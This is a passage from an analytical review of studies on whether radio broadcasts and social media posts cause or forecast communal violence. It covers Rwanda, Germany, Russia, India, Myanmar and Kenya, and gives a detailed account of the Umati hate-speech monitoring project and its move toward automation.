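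RTLM stayed on the air even though outsiders had recognised its broadcasts as incitement. Dallaire urged other governments to jam the signal during the genocide. The US Department of Defense put the cost at about $4 million, officials raised concerns about Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech, and the State Department decided against it. Yanagizawa-Drott's figure of 51,000 compares what happened with a Rwanda in which no village ever received RTLM, so it does not estimate how many people jamming would have kept out of the killing. By the time anyone asked for jamming, listeners had heard nine months of broadcasts and the killing was under way. The figure also does not account for what the extremists might have done without their station, when they still had the army, the militias and Radio Rwanda.

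## Statistical studies of online posts and violence

Unlike RTLM's listeners, social media users can reply and post their own messages, and much of what they write is a reaction to the latest attack, arrest or rumour. When hostile posts and violence rise together, the posts may be causing the violence, they may be an early sign of it without causing it, or they may be a reaction to it.

Writers on online hate often fail to distinguish between the claims that posts cause violence, precede it or follow it, although each would justify different action. If posts cause violence, removing them could save lives. If they merely precede it, removing them would not prevent the violence, but someone who read them in time could alert the police or mediators. If they only follow it, a monitor who reads them learns only about violence that has already happened.

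### Hostility after an event

Lupu, Sear and colleagues (2023), in *Offline events and online hate*, trained software to recognise seven types of hate speech on six platforms, and found that hate speech often rose after protests, elections and other offline events. Some of the types that rose had little apparent connection with the event. After the Brussels terrorist attacks of 2016, the hashtag #StopIslam trended on Twitter, according to *Shifting Patterns of Extremist Discourse on Facebook* (2026). In India, the public learned on 30 March 2020 that a Muslim convention in New Delhi had become a Covid-19 hotspot. False stories that Muslims were spreading the virus on purpose spiked the next day, according to Abraham, Lanzara and colleagues (2023) in *The Spatial Drivers of Discrimination*.

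A correlation between posts and attacks is therefore weak evidence that posts cause violence, since it could appear even if the posts never harmed anyone. Influence can also run both ways, as when a killing prompts angry posts that then help to cause a revenge killing. To isolate the effect of posts, researchers need something that changes how many people see them but has no other connection with violence, as Rwanda's hills changed how many people could receive radio broadcasts.

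### Germany: Facebook and attacks on refugees

Around a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, the economists Müller and Schwarz (2019) examined whether Facebook had helped to spread violence against refugees. They used a list, compiled by two German charities, of 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017. About two-thirds were damage to refugee homes, and the rest included 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson.

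Müller and Schwarz needed to know how much hostility to refugees was circulating each week and how many people in each town were exposed to it. To measure the hostility, they counted the posts containing the word "Flüchtling" (refugee) on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with more Facebook followers than any other in the country. To measure exposure, they looked up where the page's active users lived, and managed to place 39,632 of 93,806. Their equation covers 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks:

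attacks per asylum seeker = β × (AfD page users per resident × refugee posts that week) + town characteristics × refugee posts + week effect + town effect + error

The town effect removes lasting differences between places, such as an established neo-Nazi scene. The week effect removes anything that raised attacks everywhere at once. The coefficient β then measures how much more attacks rose in towns with many AfD users than in towns with few in weeks when the page had more posts about refugees.

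Müller and Schwarz illustrate the result with Bochum and Hannover, two cities that differ by about three AfD page users per 10,000 residents. The gap in attacks between two such cities widened by 35 percent of the average attack rate between a week with few refugee posts and a week with many. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 14 to 56 percent, and the estimate falls to roughly 25 percent when the equation includes all 29 town characteristics. The link was strongest for property damage and also appeared for assault and arson, but not for incidents at demonstrations.

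This alone does not show that Facebook contributed to the attacks, because people in towns with many AfD users might have reacted to news about refugees in any medium. Müller and Schwarz therefore studied severe internet outages. They identified 313 cases, each a town in a particular week, from user reports on the technology site Heise Online. During these outages, local posts and comments on the AfD page dropped, attacks were 70 percent below the average, and the link between refugee posts and attacks disappeared. If attacks had been causing the posts, an outage would have reduced the posts but not the attacks.

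The 70 percent figure is uncertain because attacks were rare. The records contain about one for every 150 town-weeks, so the 313 town-weeks with outages would normally contain about two. The estimated effect of an outage on the link between posts and attacks is also more than five times as large as the link itself, which suggests that its size is unreliable. To test whether the result was a coincidence, Müller and Schwarz randomly assigned 313 imaginary outages 500 times, and 97 percent of these trials gave a weaker result than the real outages. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the data are not enough to determine its size.

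They also studied eight nationwide Facebook outages, during which the rest of the internet kept working. There were about 40 percent fewer attacks in those weeks, but this figure compares a few weeks with all the others, so an unrelated quiet spell could have produced it. When they compared towns within the same weeks, the extra rise in attacks in places with many AfD users almost disappeared during the outages, though the statistical evidence for this was borderline.

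Other checks support their account. Posts on the AfD page about Muslims, Jews or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. The link between anti-refugee posts and attacks was weaker in weeks when the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's election or the European football championship held the public's attention. It also appeared when they measured Facebook use by the number of people active on Nutella's German fan page, who had no particular reason to dislike refugees. The AfD's share of the vote, unlike its share of Facebook users, did not predict where attacks would rise.

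Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook spread existing hatred to people who were close to acting on it, not that it created the hatred. They measured online hate speech crudely, by counting every post that mentioned refugees, hostile or not. After reading the posts, they were convinced that the overwhelming majority agreed with the party's line, but they did not separate calls for violence from complaints.

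Another group of economists, who studied Russia, raised a different doubt. They pointed out that hateful posts might affect when attacks happen without increasing the total. A man who already intends to burn down a hostel may do it in a week when many people are talking about refugees. The weekly pattern would then be real, but fewer posts would not mean fewer fires over a year.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, passed in June 2017, requires large social media companies to remove hateful posts within 24 hours or risk fines of up to €50 million. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2023), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, studied the law using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group after a law with the change over the same period in a group that the law should affect less. They found that far-right users' tweets about refugees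 became 4 percent less toxic and that anti-refugee hate crimes fell in towns with more far-right Facebook users. This comes closer than the outages to testing whether removing posts prevents violence, and a lasting fall in hate crimes would be hard to explain as a change in when they happened. But the drop in toxicity was small, and they measured it on Twitter while using Facebook to decide which towns the law should affect most. It is reasonable to infer that removals caused the fall in crime, but they did not observe the steps in between.

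Müller and Schwarz later reported a similar link between Twitter use and anti-Muslim hate crime in the United States. Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* and confirmed the main result. A typical difference in Twitter use between places was associated with 32 percent more hate crime.

### Russia: the spread of VK

Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) raised the doubt about timing in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, which studied the long-term effects of a social network instead of weekly changes. They relied on chance differences in how early VKontakte (VK), Russia's equivalent of Facebook, reached each city. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University, and at first people could join only by invitation through a student forum. His fellow students then brought in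 friends and relatives at home. Cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years therefore got VK sooner and had more users for years afterwards.

Economists call such an accident an instrumental variable. It changes the thing under study, here VK use, and should have no other connection with the outcome. Richer or more outward-looking cities might have sent more students to Saint Petersburg, so Bursztyn and colleagues held constant the number who had studied there a few years before or after Durov. The number of these older and younger students did not predict where VK spread.

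The data covered 625 cities. The hate crime figures, for 2007 to 2015, came from the SOVA Center, a Moscow non-profit that recorded murders, assaults and death threats motivated by hatred. The measure of earlier nationalism was each city's vote for Rodina, an openly xenophobic party, in 2003, three years before VK existed. On average, VK had no consistent effect on hate crime. In the cities where Rodina had done best, 10 percent more VK users meant 21.7 percent more hate crime, while in those where it had done worst the effect was close to zero. The effect was especially strong for attacks by several people together. No such pattern appeared in the records for 2004 to 2006, before VK could have had an effect, although those records are incomplete.

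Bursztyn and colleagues think that VK helped xenophobes find each other and also made some other people xenophobic. They tested for this persuasion with a survey of 4,447 people in 124 cities. Half saw a list of four harmless statements and said how many they agreed with, without saying which. The others saw the same list plus one more: "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the added statement, without anyone having to admit it. By this method 38 percent agreed, against 33 percent when the researchers asked directly. Where VK had 10 percent more users, the share measured with the list was 9.5 percentage points higher, but the share who admitted their dislike when asked directly was not. If people are as guarded in public posts as they are with an interviewer, xenophobia could grow in a city without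 people who monitor posts noticing.

These estimates are uncertain, partly because the number of Durov's classmates from each city predicts VK use there only moderately well. A weak instrument can give misleading results, so Bursztyn and colleagues reported wider margins of error designed for that problem. SOVA may also have heard about more crimes where more people were on VK. Bursztyn and colleagues argue against this because the effect did not shrink when they left out small cities, where news of a crime would depend most on social media, and did not grow as VK spread.

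### From hate crime to communal violence

Neither study provides much direct evidence about a country like Kenya in 2007. In Germany most incidents were damage to buildings, and no militia or government backed the attackers. The Russian study counts crimes by individuals and small groups against minorities in cities. In a conflict-prone country the targets may be able to retaliate, politicians may organise and pay for the attacks, and the police may take sides. A hostile post could matter more there, because one killing can set off a cycle of reprisals, or less, because organisers with money and weapons do not need Facebook to find recruits.

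The German method is also hard to copy in such countries. It required weekly records of violence from every town and internet outages caused by faulty equipment. Outages that a government imposes because it expects trouble cannot be used in the same way.

Neither study separated dangerous posts from other posts. The German study counts mentions of refugees and the Russian study counts accounts, so neither can show whether the hallmarks of dangerous speech that monitors look for caused the harm.

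### India: hashtags on Koo

*Online speech and communal conflict* (Schutte, Karell and Barrett, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence from a country with recurrent communal violence. The study examined Koo, an Indian network similar to Twitter that became popular with Hindu nationalists after the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) endorsed it in February 2021. The data included 22.4 million posts.

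The researchers followed two groups of hashtags on Koo. One contained "Jai Shri Ram", or "Glory to Lord Ram". For many Indians it is a devotional phrase, but Hindu nationalists adopted it after activists demolished the Babri mosque in 1992, and attackers have used it as a battle cry against Muslims and Christians. The other contained the name of Kabir, a fifteenth-century saint whose ideas drew on both Hinduism and Islam, and whom people invoke to call for harmony. The researchers calculated each group's daily share of all Hindi activity on Koo from September 2020 to February 2022 and compared it with the number of attacks on religious minorities the next day in each of the ten mainly Hindi-speaking states of northern and central India. Documentation of the Oppressed, an Indian non-profit, had recorded 99 attacks there, some of them harassment or property damage without physical violence.

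With the state, the week, internet outages and relations with Pakistan held constant, a rise of one percentage point in the share of "Jai Shri Ram" hashtags was associated with about 0.0016 more attacks per state the next day, roughly 9 percent of the average. If the higher share lasted, that would mean one extra attack across the ten states about every two months. The same rise in the share of Kabir hashtags was associated with a decrease three times as large.

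Further tests in *Online speech and communal conflict* are consistent with the posts having had an influence. The researchers found no link when they tested whether attacks predicted hashtags, so these hashtags did not behave like the reactions that followed the Brussels attacks. Hashtags about cricket, another subject with wide appeal, did not predict attacks. The link between the posts and attacks appeared only after the BJP's endorsement had brought likely attackers to the platform, and it broke down when internet outages affected more of a state's districts.

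The outages are weaker evidence here than in Germany. Schutte and colleagues treat them as outside shocks, but PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where Schutte works, described them as government-imposed shutdowns when it announced the study. A government that cuts the internet because it expects a riot probably also sends more police, and either step could break the link between hashtags and attacks. The hashtag share is also a single daily figure for all Hindi posts, so the study cannot show whether posts from a state preceded attacks in that state. A religious procession or political rally could increase both the hashtags and the attacks within a day or two, and controls for the week would not remove that effect.

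Schutte and colleagues acknowledge that an observational study cannot prove causation. PRIO went further in its announcement, referring to "hateful posts" and saying that the shutdowns tested whether the link was causal. In the article, Schutte and colleagues stress that most "Jai Shri Ram" posts on Koo were positive in tone and did not count as hate speech. Software that looks for insults would therefore miss these posts, and a word list that included the phrase would flag millions of worshippers. If the study is right, the warning sign was how often people used an ordinary religious phrase, which no single post would have shown.

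### Myanmar: access to Facebook

Most people in Myanmar first got online in the past decade or so, by mobile phone and mainly through the Facebook app. Researchers have therefore asked whether places with better access had more violence. Bergren and Bailard (2017) compared ethnic groups' access to mobile phones with how often they fought the state, before and after phones became widely available. They found only marginal support for an effect of phone access on fighting.

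In *When Facebook Is the Internet*, Tähtinen (2021) used mobile phone coverage to estimate where people could reach Facebook, and concluded that access had reduced conflict on average. The 2024 version of the paper found no association between access and either the likelihood or the intensity of conflict, except in the violence connected with the Rohingya crisis, where there was suggestive evidence that access was associated with a slightly higher probability of conflict. The change between versions shows how much the result depends on choices in the analysis.

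Finding no effect does not show that the hate campaign on Facebook was harmless. Phone coverage, like the reach of RTLM's signal, is only a rough guide to who received the message. Access also brings news, family contact and appeals for calm, so a study of access measures the combined effect of these and the hate speech.

Six weeks after the military coup of February 2021, Myanmar's regime blocked mobile data across the country. In *Technology of liberation or control*, Fertig mapped mobile signal strength with a radio propagation model, much as Yanagizawa-Drott had done for RTLM, and compared townships that had more access before the shutdown with townships that had less. Daily Facebook posts fell by more than half and protests by about 25 percent. For every 10,000 more people connected in a township, protests fell by a further 8 to 9 percent. The shutdown had no corresponding effect on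 armed clashes or attacks on civilians. Over a longer period, however, places with more internet access had more political violence, according to the summary of the same title by Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), which supported the early stages of the study.

Fertig's result weakens the case for shutting down the internet to stop violence, since the shutdown here mainly stopped peaceful protest. The result is less relevant to incitement between communities, because the violence after the coup was largely between the army and its opponents.

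An experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina also suggests that less social media use does not always mean less hostility. Researchers had some people stay off Facebook during genocide commemorations. Those people came to think worse of other ethnic groups than people who stayed on, according to the review in Schutte and colleagues, who add that the result does not seem to hold in other countries. The experiment measured attitudes, and nobody knows whether violence would follow the same pattern.

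### Ethiopia and Bangladesh: evidence from accounts

*Silenced voices* (2024) draws on people's accounts of the war in northern Ethiopia and concludes that social media worsened the conflict by spreading ethnic hate speech and threats. It also describes media reports of rape that damaged women's dignity and safety. Such accounts can show how posts hurt people and what form the threats took, but not how much violence would have happened without Facebook in a war between armies.

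The sequence is clearer in Bangladesh. *Sociological perspectives of social media, rumors, and attacks on minorities* describes a pattern that has recurred since an attack at Ramu in 2012. A rumour that someone from a minority has insulted Islam spreads in a local group and then quickly online, and a crowd attacks. Such rumours may be both a cause and a warning of violence, but studying attacks alone can't show how often rumours lead to them. Researchers who start with attacks and look back for rumours will find one nearly every time. They would also have to count the rumours that no attack followed, and nobody knows how many there were.

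None of the statistical studies above covers Nigeria, Sri Lanka or Sudan. Monitors in those countries who rely on the studies have to assume that results from Hindi-speaking India or Germany apply to different languages, platforms and armed groups.

### Posts as a warning

Testing whether posts can warn of violence is different from testing whether they cause it. To test for warning, a researcher would first build a forecast from past violence and basic facts about each place, such as its population and election dates. This forecast would be hard to improve on because violence tends to recur in the same places. The researcher would then build a second forecast that adds social media data, test both on events not used to build either, and count the attacks each correctly predicted and the false alarms each produced. The researcher would also have to fix how many days ahead the forecasts were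 made.

None of the studies above did this. The German study compares posts with attacks in the same week, so it provides no warning time, and its full model accounts for less than 5 percent of the variation in attacks. The Russian study adds up crimes over nine years, which may show where hate crime is more likely but not when. Fertig and Tähtinen measured access and did not test whether the content of posts predicted attacks.

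The India study comes closest to forecasting attacks. It links hashtag use to attacks one day later and finds similar results for average use over the previous two to seven days. One of its models also accounts for earlier attacks. But the researchers fitted their equations to all 99 attacks and held none back to test whether the equations could predict them. The study therefore reports a statistical association with a possible lead time of one to seven days, but no error rates. Such an association may be of little use to a forecaster, as Danning found with RTLM reception.

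Forecasting is even harder because attacks are rare. The India study covers ten states over 531 days, or 5,310 combinations of state and day, and at most 99 of those had an attack. A warning system that caught 70 percent of those and raised a false alarm on 10 percent of the others would give about 69 correct alarms and 521 false ones, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be wrong. Each alarm would also cover an entire state for a day, and one of the states, Uttar Pradesh, has more than 200 million people. The police could not act on an alarm without knowing the district.

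Kenya's Umati monitors recorded plenty of violent speech before the 2013 election, but widespread violence did not follow. Training a warning system only on crises that ended in killing would leave out such cases. The training data would also need to include many quiet periods, with posts collected in the same way throughout, and platforms make that difficult. Koo, for example, cut off the India researchers' access to its data when it introduced authentication keys in December 2022, and announced in July 2024 that it was shutting down.

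## Monitoring by hand: the Umati project in Kenya

From September 2012 to May 2013, Umati's staff read Kenyan web pages and copied out what they found instead of downloading posts in bulk. They concentrated on the internet because hardly anyone had recorded the online messages that Kenyans blamed for the violence after the 2007 election.

### Radio and text messages in 2007 and 2008

Voting on 27 December 2007 was peaceful. Three days later, amid rumours of rigging, officials abruptly swore in the incumbent president, Mwai Kibaki, and the government ordered television stations to stop broadcasting live. Violence broke out almost at once. According to UNESCO's study *Countering Online Hate Speech*, people in the slums told one another that their rivals were planning to attack, kill or evict them. David Kobia, who ran one of Kenya's oldest web forums, Mashada, hired moderators to control the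 abuse there, but gave up and closed the forum at the end of January 2008.

Many people also blamed vernacular radio stations, which broadcast in the language of one ethnic group rather than in English or Kiswahili. Benesch reports that presenters and callers had used hateful language on air in the months before the vote. The best-known case is that of Joshua arap Sang, who presented the morning show on Kass FM, a Kalenjin-language station. iHub's *Building an Intelligent Umati Monitor* (2015) states as fact that he used code to tell listeners where and when to attack supporters of the rival party. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court (ICC) charged him with crimes against humanity, and according to Bruce-Lockhart (2023), he became the first journalist to stand trial there. In April 2016, the judges ended the case without convicting or acquitting him.

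iHub itself concedes that there are few documented cases of hate speech leading to violence in that election. The evidence on Kenyan radio is therefore much thinner than the evidence on RTLM.

### Six readers and a form

Umati began with five monitors. Four covered the languages of Kenya's largest ethnic groups (Kikuyu, Luhya, Kalenjin and Luo), and the fifth covered Kiswahili and Sheng, a slang that mixes Kiswahili with English. A Somali speaker joined them in February 2013. Angela Crandall, iHub's research manager, explained that software might fail to interpret hate speech in vernaculars, according to *Kenya's online hate speech 'spiked' before March elections* (ITWeb Africa, 2013). The Kenyan government was reportedly using software for the same purpose.

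Each monitor spent eight hours a day reading social media, blogs, forums and online newspapers. A statement qualified if it attacked people as members of a group and contained either one of the three hallmarks or a call to violent action. The monitors left out a comment that called Raila Odinga an "aging baboon" because it attacked him as a politician rather than as a Luo.

The monitor pasted each qualifying statement into an online form with 17 questions, translating it into English if necessary. Some answers could simply be copied, such as the link, the author's name, the language and the type of page. Others required judgement. The monitor had to decide whether the text used a proverb or a coded phrase, such as the saying about one rotten apple spoiling the sack, whom the audience was most likely to act against, and whether the text encouraged the audience to discriminate, loot, riot,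 beat, evict or kill. The monitor also noted any place or event the statement mentioned and how many likes, shares or replies it had received.

Monitors worked with four or five programs open at once, and the work was slow, dull and unpleasant. iHub gave them lunches, free counselling and up to three days' leave every three months, and sent them to talks and media events to keep up their morale. Even so, iHub reports that productivity fell, monitors flagged harmless statements and missed harmful ones, and the project had to retrain or replace people after three to five months. Every additional monitor needed training, a computer and a desk, so the project could not easily grow.

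### How a statement got its score

The monitors gave each statement two scores from 1 to 3. The first, M, measured how inflammatory the content was. A call to discriminate scored 1 or 2, and a call to riot or loot scored 2 or 3. A call to evict, beat or kill always scored 3, as did a claim that another group was about to attack or was spoiling the purity of the speaker's group. The guide set no score for the remaining hallmark, comparing people with animals, although the monitors had collected more than two dozen animal names used this way, including weevil and dinosaur.

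The second score, N, measured the speaker's influence over the audience. The monitor estimated it from the kind of speaker (a politician, a blogger, an anonymous commenter), the people the statement called on to act, and the response it received. A score of 1 meant little influence and 3 meant a lot.

The two scores together decided which of three categories, or "buckets", the statement went into. iHub printed two versions of this rule in the same report. The table shows the version in the main text, with the one in the report's diagrams in brackets where they differ.

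| Inflammatory content | Little influence (N1) | Some influence (N2) | A lot of influence (N3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Offensive | Offensive (diagrams: moderately dangerous) | Moderately dangerous (diagrams: extremely dangerous) |
| M2 | Moderately dangerous (diagrams: offensive) | Moderately dangerous | Extremely dangerous |
| M3 | Extremely dangerous (diagrams: moderately dangerous) | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous |

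One comment in the collection told a community to leave Nyanza, a province in western Kenya. Suppose its author was anonymous and nobody replied. A call to evict scores M3, and an unknown author with no response scores N1, so the comment is extremely dangerous under the rule in the text. In the diagrams, M and N are swapped, and the same comment is only moderately dangerous. Four of the nine possible pairs change category because of the swap. The difference mattered in practice because Umati forwarded extremely dangerous statements to Uchaguzi.

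It is unclear which version the monitors used. iHub wrote in early 2013 that the middle category included some very inflammatory statements by people with modest influence. That is possible only under the diagrams' version, because the text's version always puts M3 statements in the top category. Benesch, however, reports that a quarter of all the statements were in the top category and contained a call to kill, beat or evict. iHub gives the same share for all such calls, as one would expect if they all went into the top category automatically, as in the text's version. The text's version gives more weight to content and the diagrams' version to the speaker, so the choice between them can determine whether an angry statement by someone with little influence ranks above or below a mildly hostile one by a politician.

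Both versions of the formula score the content, the speaker's influence and, only so far as it shows in the wording, the social and historical context. They leave out the other two of Benesch's five factors, the audience's susceptibility and the means by which the message spread. The monitors recorded the language and the platform on the form, but these did not affect the category. A call to evict posted in Kalenjin to a closed group of frightened neighbours would get the same score as one tweeted in English to strangers, if the monitor judged the two speakers equally influential.

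The scores were unreliable. When iHub checked the data, it found several calls to evict in the offensive category, where neither version of the rule could have put them. Staff had to go through the whole collection again, and iHub concluded that the process had a "large margin of error". With roughly one monitor for each language, a second person could seldom rate the same statement independently. The 2015 report gives no figure for annotator agreement, the usual measure of how often two people give the same post the same label.

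### What the monitors found

The 2015 report gives a total of more than 7,000 statements, Benesch gives 5,683, and iHub gave more than 6,600 when former members looked back on the project in 2018. The totals may differ because the team removed duplicates or counted different months. The accounts agree that about one statement in four was a call to kill, beat or forcibly evict people because of the group they belonged to, a much higher share than the Kenyan team had expected.

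That quarter is a share of the statements that the monitors selected, all of which attacked a group and contained a hallmark or a call to violence. It does not show how common such calls were among all Kenyan posts. It also cannot show whether Kenyans were angrier than before the 2007 election, because nobody had collected posts in the same way then.

Most spikes followed events. iHub listed grenade attacks, a strike by minibus drivers, opinion polls, party nominations, the Kenyan army's war in Somalia and a loss by the football club Gor Mahia. Commenters mostly learned of these events from the news, so the monitors were often recording reactions. Their records could show which groups Kenyans blamed for a grenade attack, but not that an attack was coming.

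The counts would also have been hard to use as a warning. In early 2013, iHub reported that extremely dangerous statements had declined between November and January. But Benesch, who advised the project, wrote that the monitors saw inflammatory speech become more common and more virulent in January. According to ITWeb Africa, extremely dangerous statements then rose from 197 in February to 321 in March, and offensive ones from 122 to 405. The vote was on 4 March, so many of the March statements probably came after it. The sixth monitor, who joined in February, may also account for part of the increase, since more monitors will find more hate speech.

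Facebook supplied 90 percent of the statements and Twitter 3 percent, according to the 2015 report. (Benesch's figures are over 83 percent and under 5 percent.) These shares depend on how many Kenyans used each site and how much of each the monitors read, but Benesch thought the gap was too wide for such differences to explain. The team noticed that Kenyans on Twitter publicly ridiculed people who posted ethnic insults, and that some of those ridiculed withdrew the tweet or closed their accounts in response. Kagonya Awori, who led the project, called this "KOT cuffing", after the hashtag for "Kenyans on Twitter".

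The design of the two sites made such a response easier on Twitter. *Countering Online Hate Speech* explains that all of a user's tweets appeared on one timeline that every follower could see, while on Facebook the same person could keep a respectable profile and post abuse in a group that critics never visited. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test whether the ridicule reduced hate speech or merely moved it elsewhere.

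The project had recruited its monitors for their mother tongues, but very few of the statements were purely in an ethnic language. Most were in English, Kiswahili, Sheng or Kenyan English slang. The monitors' language skills still helped, because an English sentence could contain a vernacular insult. The team was surprised that 94 percent of the writers used a name, but that figure includes pseudonyms, because the monitors could not tell real names from invented ones.

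In May 2013 the team ran a small exploratory survey of what Kenyans understood by hate speech. Respondents included personal insults, propaganda and negative comments about politicians, most of which Umati had deliberately left out. Their definition was also broader than Kenyan law, which covered only ethnic hatred. A project that relied on the public to report hate speech could therefore expect many reports of insults and criticism aimed at politicians. Nanjira Sambuli, who later led Umati, told the UNESCO researchers that broadcasters would invite the team to discuss hate speech and "we ended up talking about freedom".

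### Why the election stayed calm

The 2013 election was calm only by comparison with the previous one. Violence between communities killed more than 477 people during 2012 and early 2013, according to Human Rights Watch figures that Benesch cites, and separatists killed at least 13 on the night before the vote. In September 2012 a member of parliament, Ferdinand Waititu, told a rally in Nairobi that all Maasai must leave the area, and three Maasai died in the clashes that followed. Because he said it in person, a monitor reading Facebook could have learned of it only from people's reactions. But the violence did not reach the scale of 2007, even though Odinga again lost and alleged fraud.

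Benesch gives much of the credit to what Kenyans called "peace propaganda". Newspapers, churches, footballers, a paint company and a paramilitary police unit appealed for calm. She thinks it undeniable that together these appeals helped. Two of the efforts she describes were evaluated, one by outsiders and one by its own organisers.

Evaluators from the University of Pennsylvania showed one group of Kenyans four episodes about inflammatory speech from the television comedy *Vioja Mahakamani* ("drama in the courtroom"), and showed another group unrelated episodes. The first group better understood that leaders use incitement for their own advantage. In a separate project, a Kenyan group called Sisi ni Amani ("We are Peace") sent more than 680,000 text messages to about 65,000 subscribers around the election, timed to local incidents such as long queues or an explosion. Of nearly 8,000 subscribers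 who answered a survey, 92 percent thought that the messages had done good, but the respondents had chosen to take part. Neither evaluation measured violence, so the evidence shows only that some people became more sceptical of incitement and that others liked the messages.

The leaders also behaved differently. In 2007 the opposition had no confidence in the courts, but in 2013 Odinga took his complaint to a reformed Supreme Court and said he would accept its ruling. The winner, Uhuru Kenyatta, and his running mate, William Ruto, both faced charges at the ICC over the earlier violence. Benesch thinks these charges probably deterred others from incitement. Kenyatta is a Kikuyu and Ruto a Kalenjin, and their communities had fought each other in 2007–08, but the two men were now campaigning on the same ticket.

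A less flattering explanation is that the state and the media kept Kenyans quiet. Bowman and Bowman (2016), in *Censorship or self-control?*, describe a heavy police and military presence, rules to stop people using phones anonymously, and filtering equipment that the government required phone companies to install. They also credit the peace campaign and Kenyans who censored themselves. From interviews with voters in the week of the election, and a national poll about a year later that asked people which political text messages they remembered receiving on election day, they concluded that hate speech by text message had declined since the previous election. Memories a year old are weak evidence of a decline, and the speech may have moved from text messages to social media, as *Digital Dangers*, which the Institute for Human Rights and Business produced with the cooperation of the phone company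 Safaricom, suggests.

The cartoonist Patrick Gathara called the calm a "peace coma". Journalists who feared being blamed again asked few questions about the repeated delays in announcing the election result, and the police quickly dispersed Odinga's supporters when they protested. At a workshop that Benesch held in Nairobi in April 2013, the mostly younger audience rejected the phrase, and some thought the press had been right to hold back. Gathara could be right about what was lost even if the restraint did prevent killings.

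These explanations are compatible, and it is impossible to tell from a single election how much each contributed. Observers saw politicians and police change their behaviour, whereas the effect of the peace messages on violence is inferred from attitudes. iHub concluded from the calm that online hate speech alone was not a reliable precursor of violence, and treated such speech as a glimpse of what Kenyans were already saying offline.

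Some of the people writing the posts may never have been likely to attack anyone. In a January 2013 *Guardian* article preserved by News Sniffer, Awori asked whether they were "just talking" or had the mettle to act. A little over a third of Kenyans were online then, and about half of those used Facebook. They were more urban, educated and wealthy than the rest of the country. Maweu, in *The Ethnic Hate Speech Was Networked*, considers whether social media gave Kenyans a space to vent their grievances. Umati's report for March 2013, quoted by IWPR (the Institute for War and Peace Reporting), said that much of the "violence" had shifted online. If online abuse had replaced physical attacks, that would be a reason to leave some of it in place, but no one has shown that it did.

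Umati's own effect on the election is just as uncertain. Its early report said that the project did not aim to find or prosecute anyone, yet Nation's *New project to check hate speech on Facebook, Twitter* described its purpose as reporting dangerous posts to the authorities. Crandall also told ITWeb Africa that the project passed posts to the police or the National Cohesion and Integration Commission, the state body that deals with ethnic hatred. The commission referred many hate speech cases to prosecutors, but by early 2014 no court had fully tried one. Neither iHub's reports nor Benesch's gives an example of an attack that Umati's reporting stopped. The monitoring had a clearer influence on public education. Its findings prompted Nipe Ukweli ("Give me truth"), a campaign that taught people in violence-prone parts of Nairobi to question rumours.

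### Handing part of the work to software

The second phase, Umati II, began in July 2013. The aim was to make monitoring cheap enough to continue between elections and to use in other countries, and the MacArthur Foundation's *iHub Research* page records a grant of $200,000 towards it. iHub planned a separate program for each step that the monitors had done by hand. By July 2015, two years later, progress was uneven:

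| Program | Task | Status in July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Trawler | Collect posts continuously from Facebook, Twitter and the comment service Disqus | In use |
| Sieve | Keep only potentially dangerous posts | Incomplete |
| Tagger | Fill in the form | Could only mark Twitter posts as true or false |
| Bucket | Apply the scoring rule | Incomplete |
| Report generator | Analyse trends, including the general mood on Twitter | In use |

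The programs that collected and summarised posts worked, but those meant to assess them did not. The Trawler could run all night, so it would capture the first reactions to an unexpected riot. The Sieve searched for words that people might use against a tribe, race or gender. Benesch had recommended using software only for a broad search and leaving the finer judgements to people.

iHub divided the form in the same way. Software would fill in the date, the place and the speaker's name. People would still decide whether a statement contained a hallmark, how inflammatory it was and how much influence its author had. iHub's reason was that those who live in a country understand its history and norms best, and that a statement can attack a group without containing a single harsh word. Present-day language models can attempt these judgements, but the software available to iHub could not.

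This division of work did not fix the project's main weakness, inconsistent coding. iHub hoped that software would solve the problem, but the scores that monitors had given inconsistently in the first phase were still left to people. The Sieve would also learn from the monitors' labels, so it could repeat their mistakes.

The plan risked losing some posts. Originally, a statement that attacked a group needed either a hallmark or a call to violence to qualify. Since the software could not recognise hallmarks, iHub proposed that it select posts by their target and their call to violence, and that people check for hallmarks afterwards. If the Sieve had required a call to violence, a post that compared a community to vermin without calling for violence would have been filtered out before anyone read it.

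iHub published its code and helped groups elsewhere to adopt the method, including in Nigeria, South Sudan and Myanmar. In an article for DW Akademie, the training arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Sambuli argued that monitors should also study how other users respond, and that platforms which rush to delete hate speech destroy evidence about the grievances behind it.

### Lexicons from local experts

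PeaceTech Lab, a Washington non-profit, tried to put local knowledge into a form that software could search. Its staff asked people in a conflict area which words were dangerous there and what they meant, and compiled the answers into a lexicon. They developed the approach in South Sudan and used it in the Kenyan port city of Mombasa between May and July 2017, during another tense election campaign. Van Metre describes the steps in *Youth and Radicalization in Mombasa, Kenya*.

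The researchers chose four communities, two of which local people considered more exposed to violent extremist groups than the others. They asked 100 young people in a paper survey which hateful terms and which messages of peace they saw on social media. Local organisations helped recruit students, mosque-goers, and employed and unemployed youth in each community. Next, a focus group in each community ranked the terms and explained the context in which people used them. The researchers interviewed two knowledgeable residents per community, had two more groups check the results, and sent the draft to reviewers. They produced a main and a secondary list of hateful terms for each community, as well as a list of peace terms.

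This procedure addresses a problem that Umati never solved, which was that a single monitor decided what a phrase meant. In Mombasa, a term had to pass several groups of people who might correct one another. Asking separately in each neighbourhood also allowed for local differences. Communities with more extremist activity reported more extremist hate speech, while most hateful terms in the others concerned political grievances. Van Metre presents this as a correlation from a small, experimental study, and it is based on what residents said they saw, not on a count of posts.

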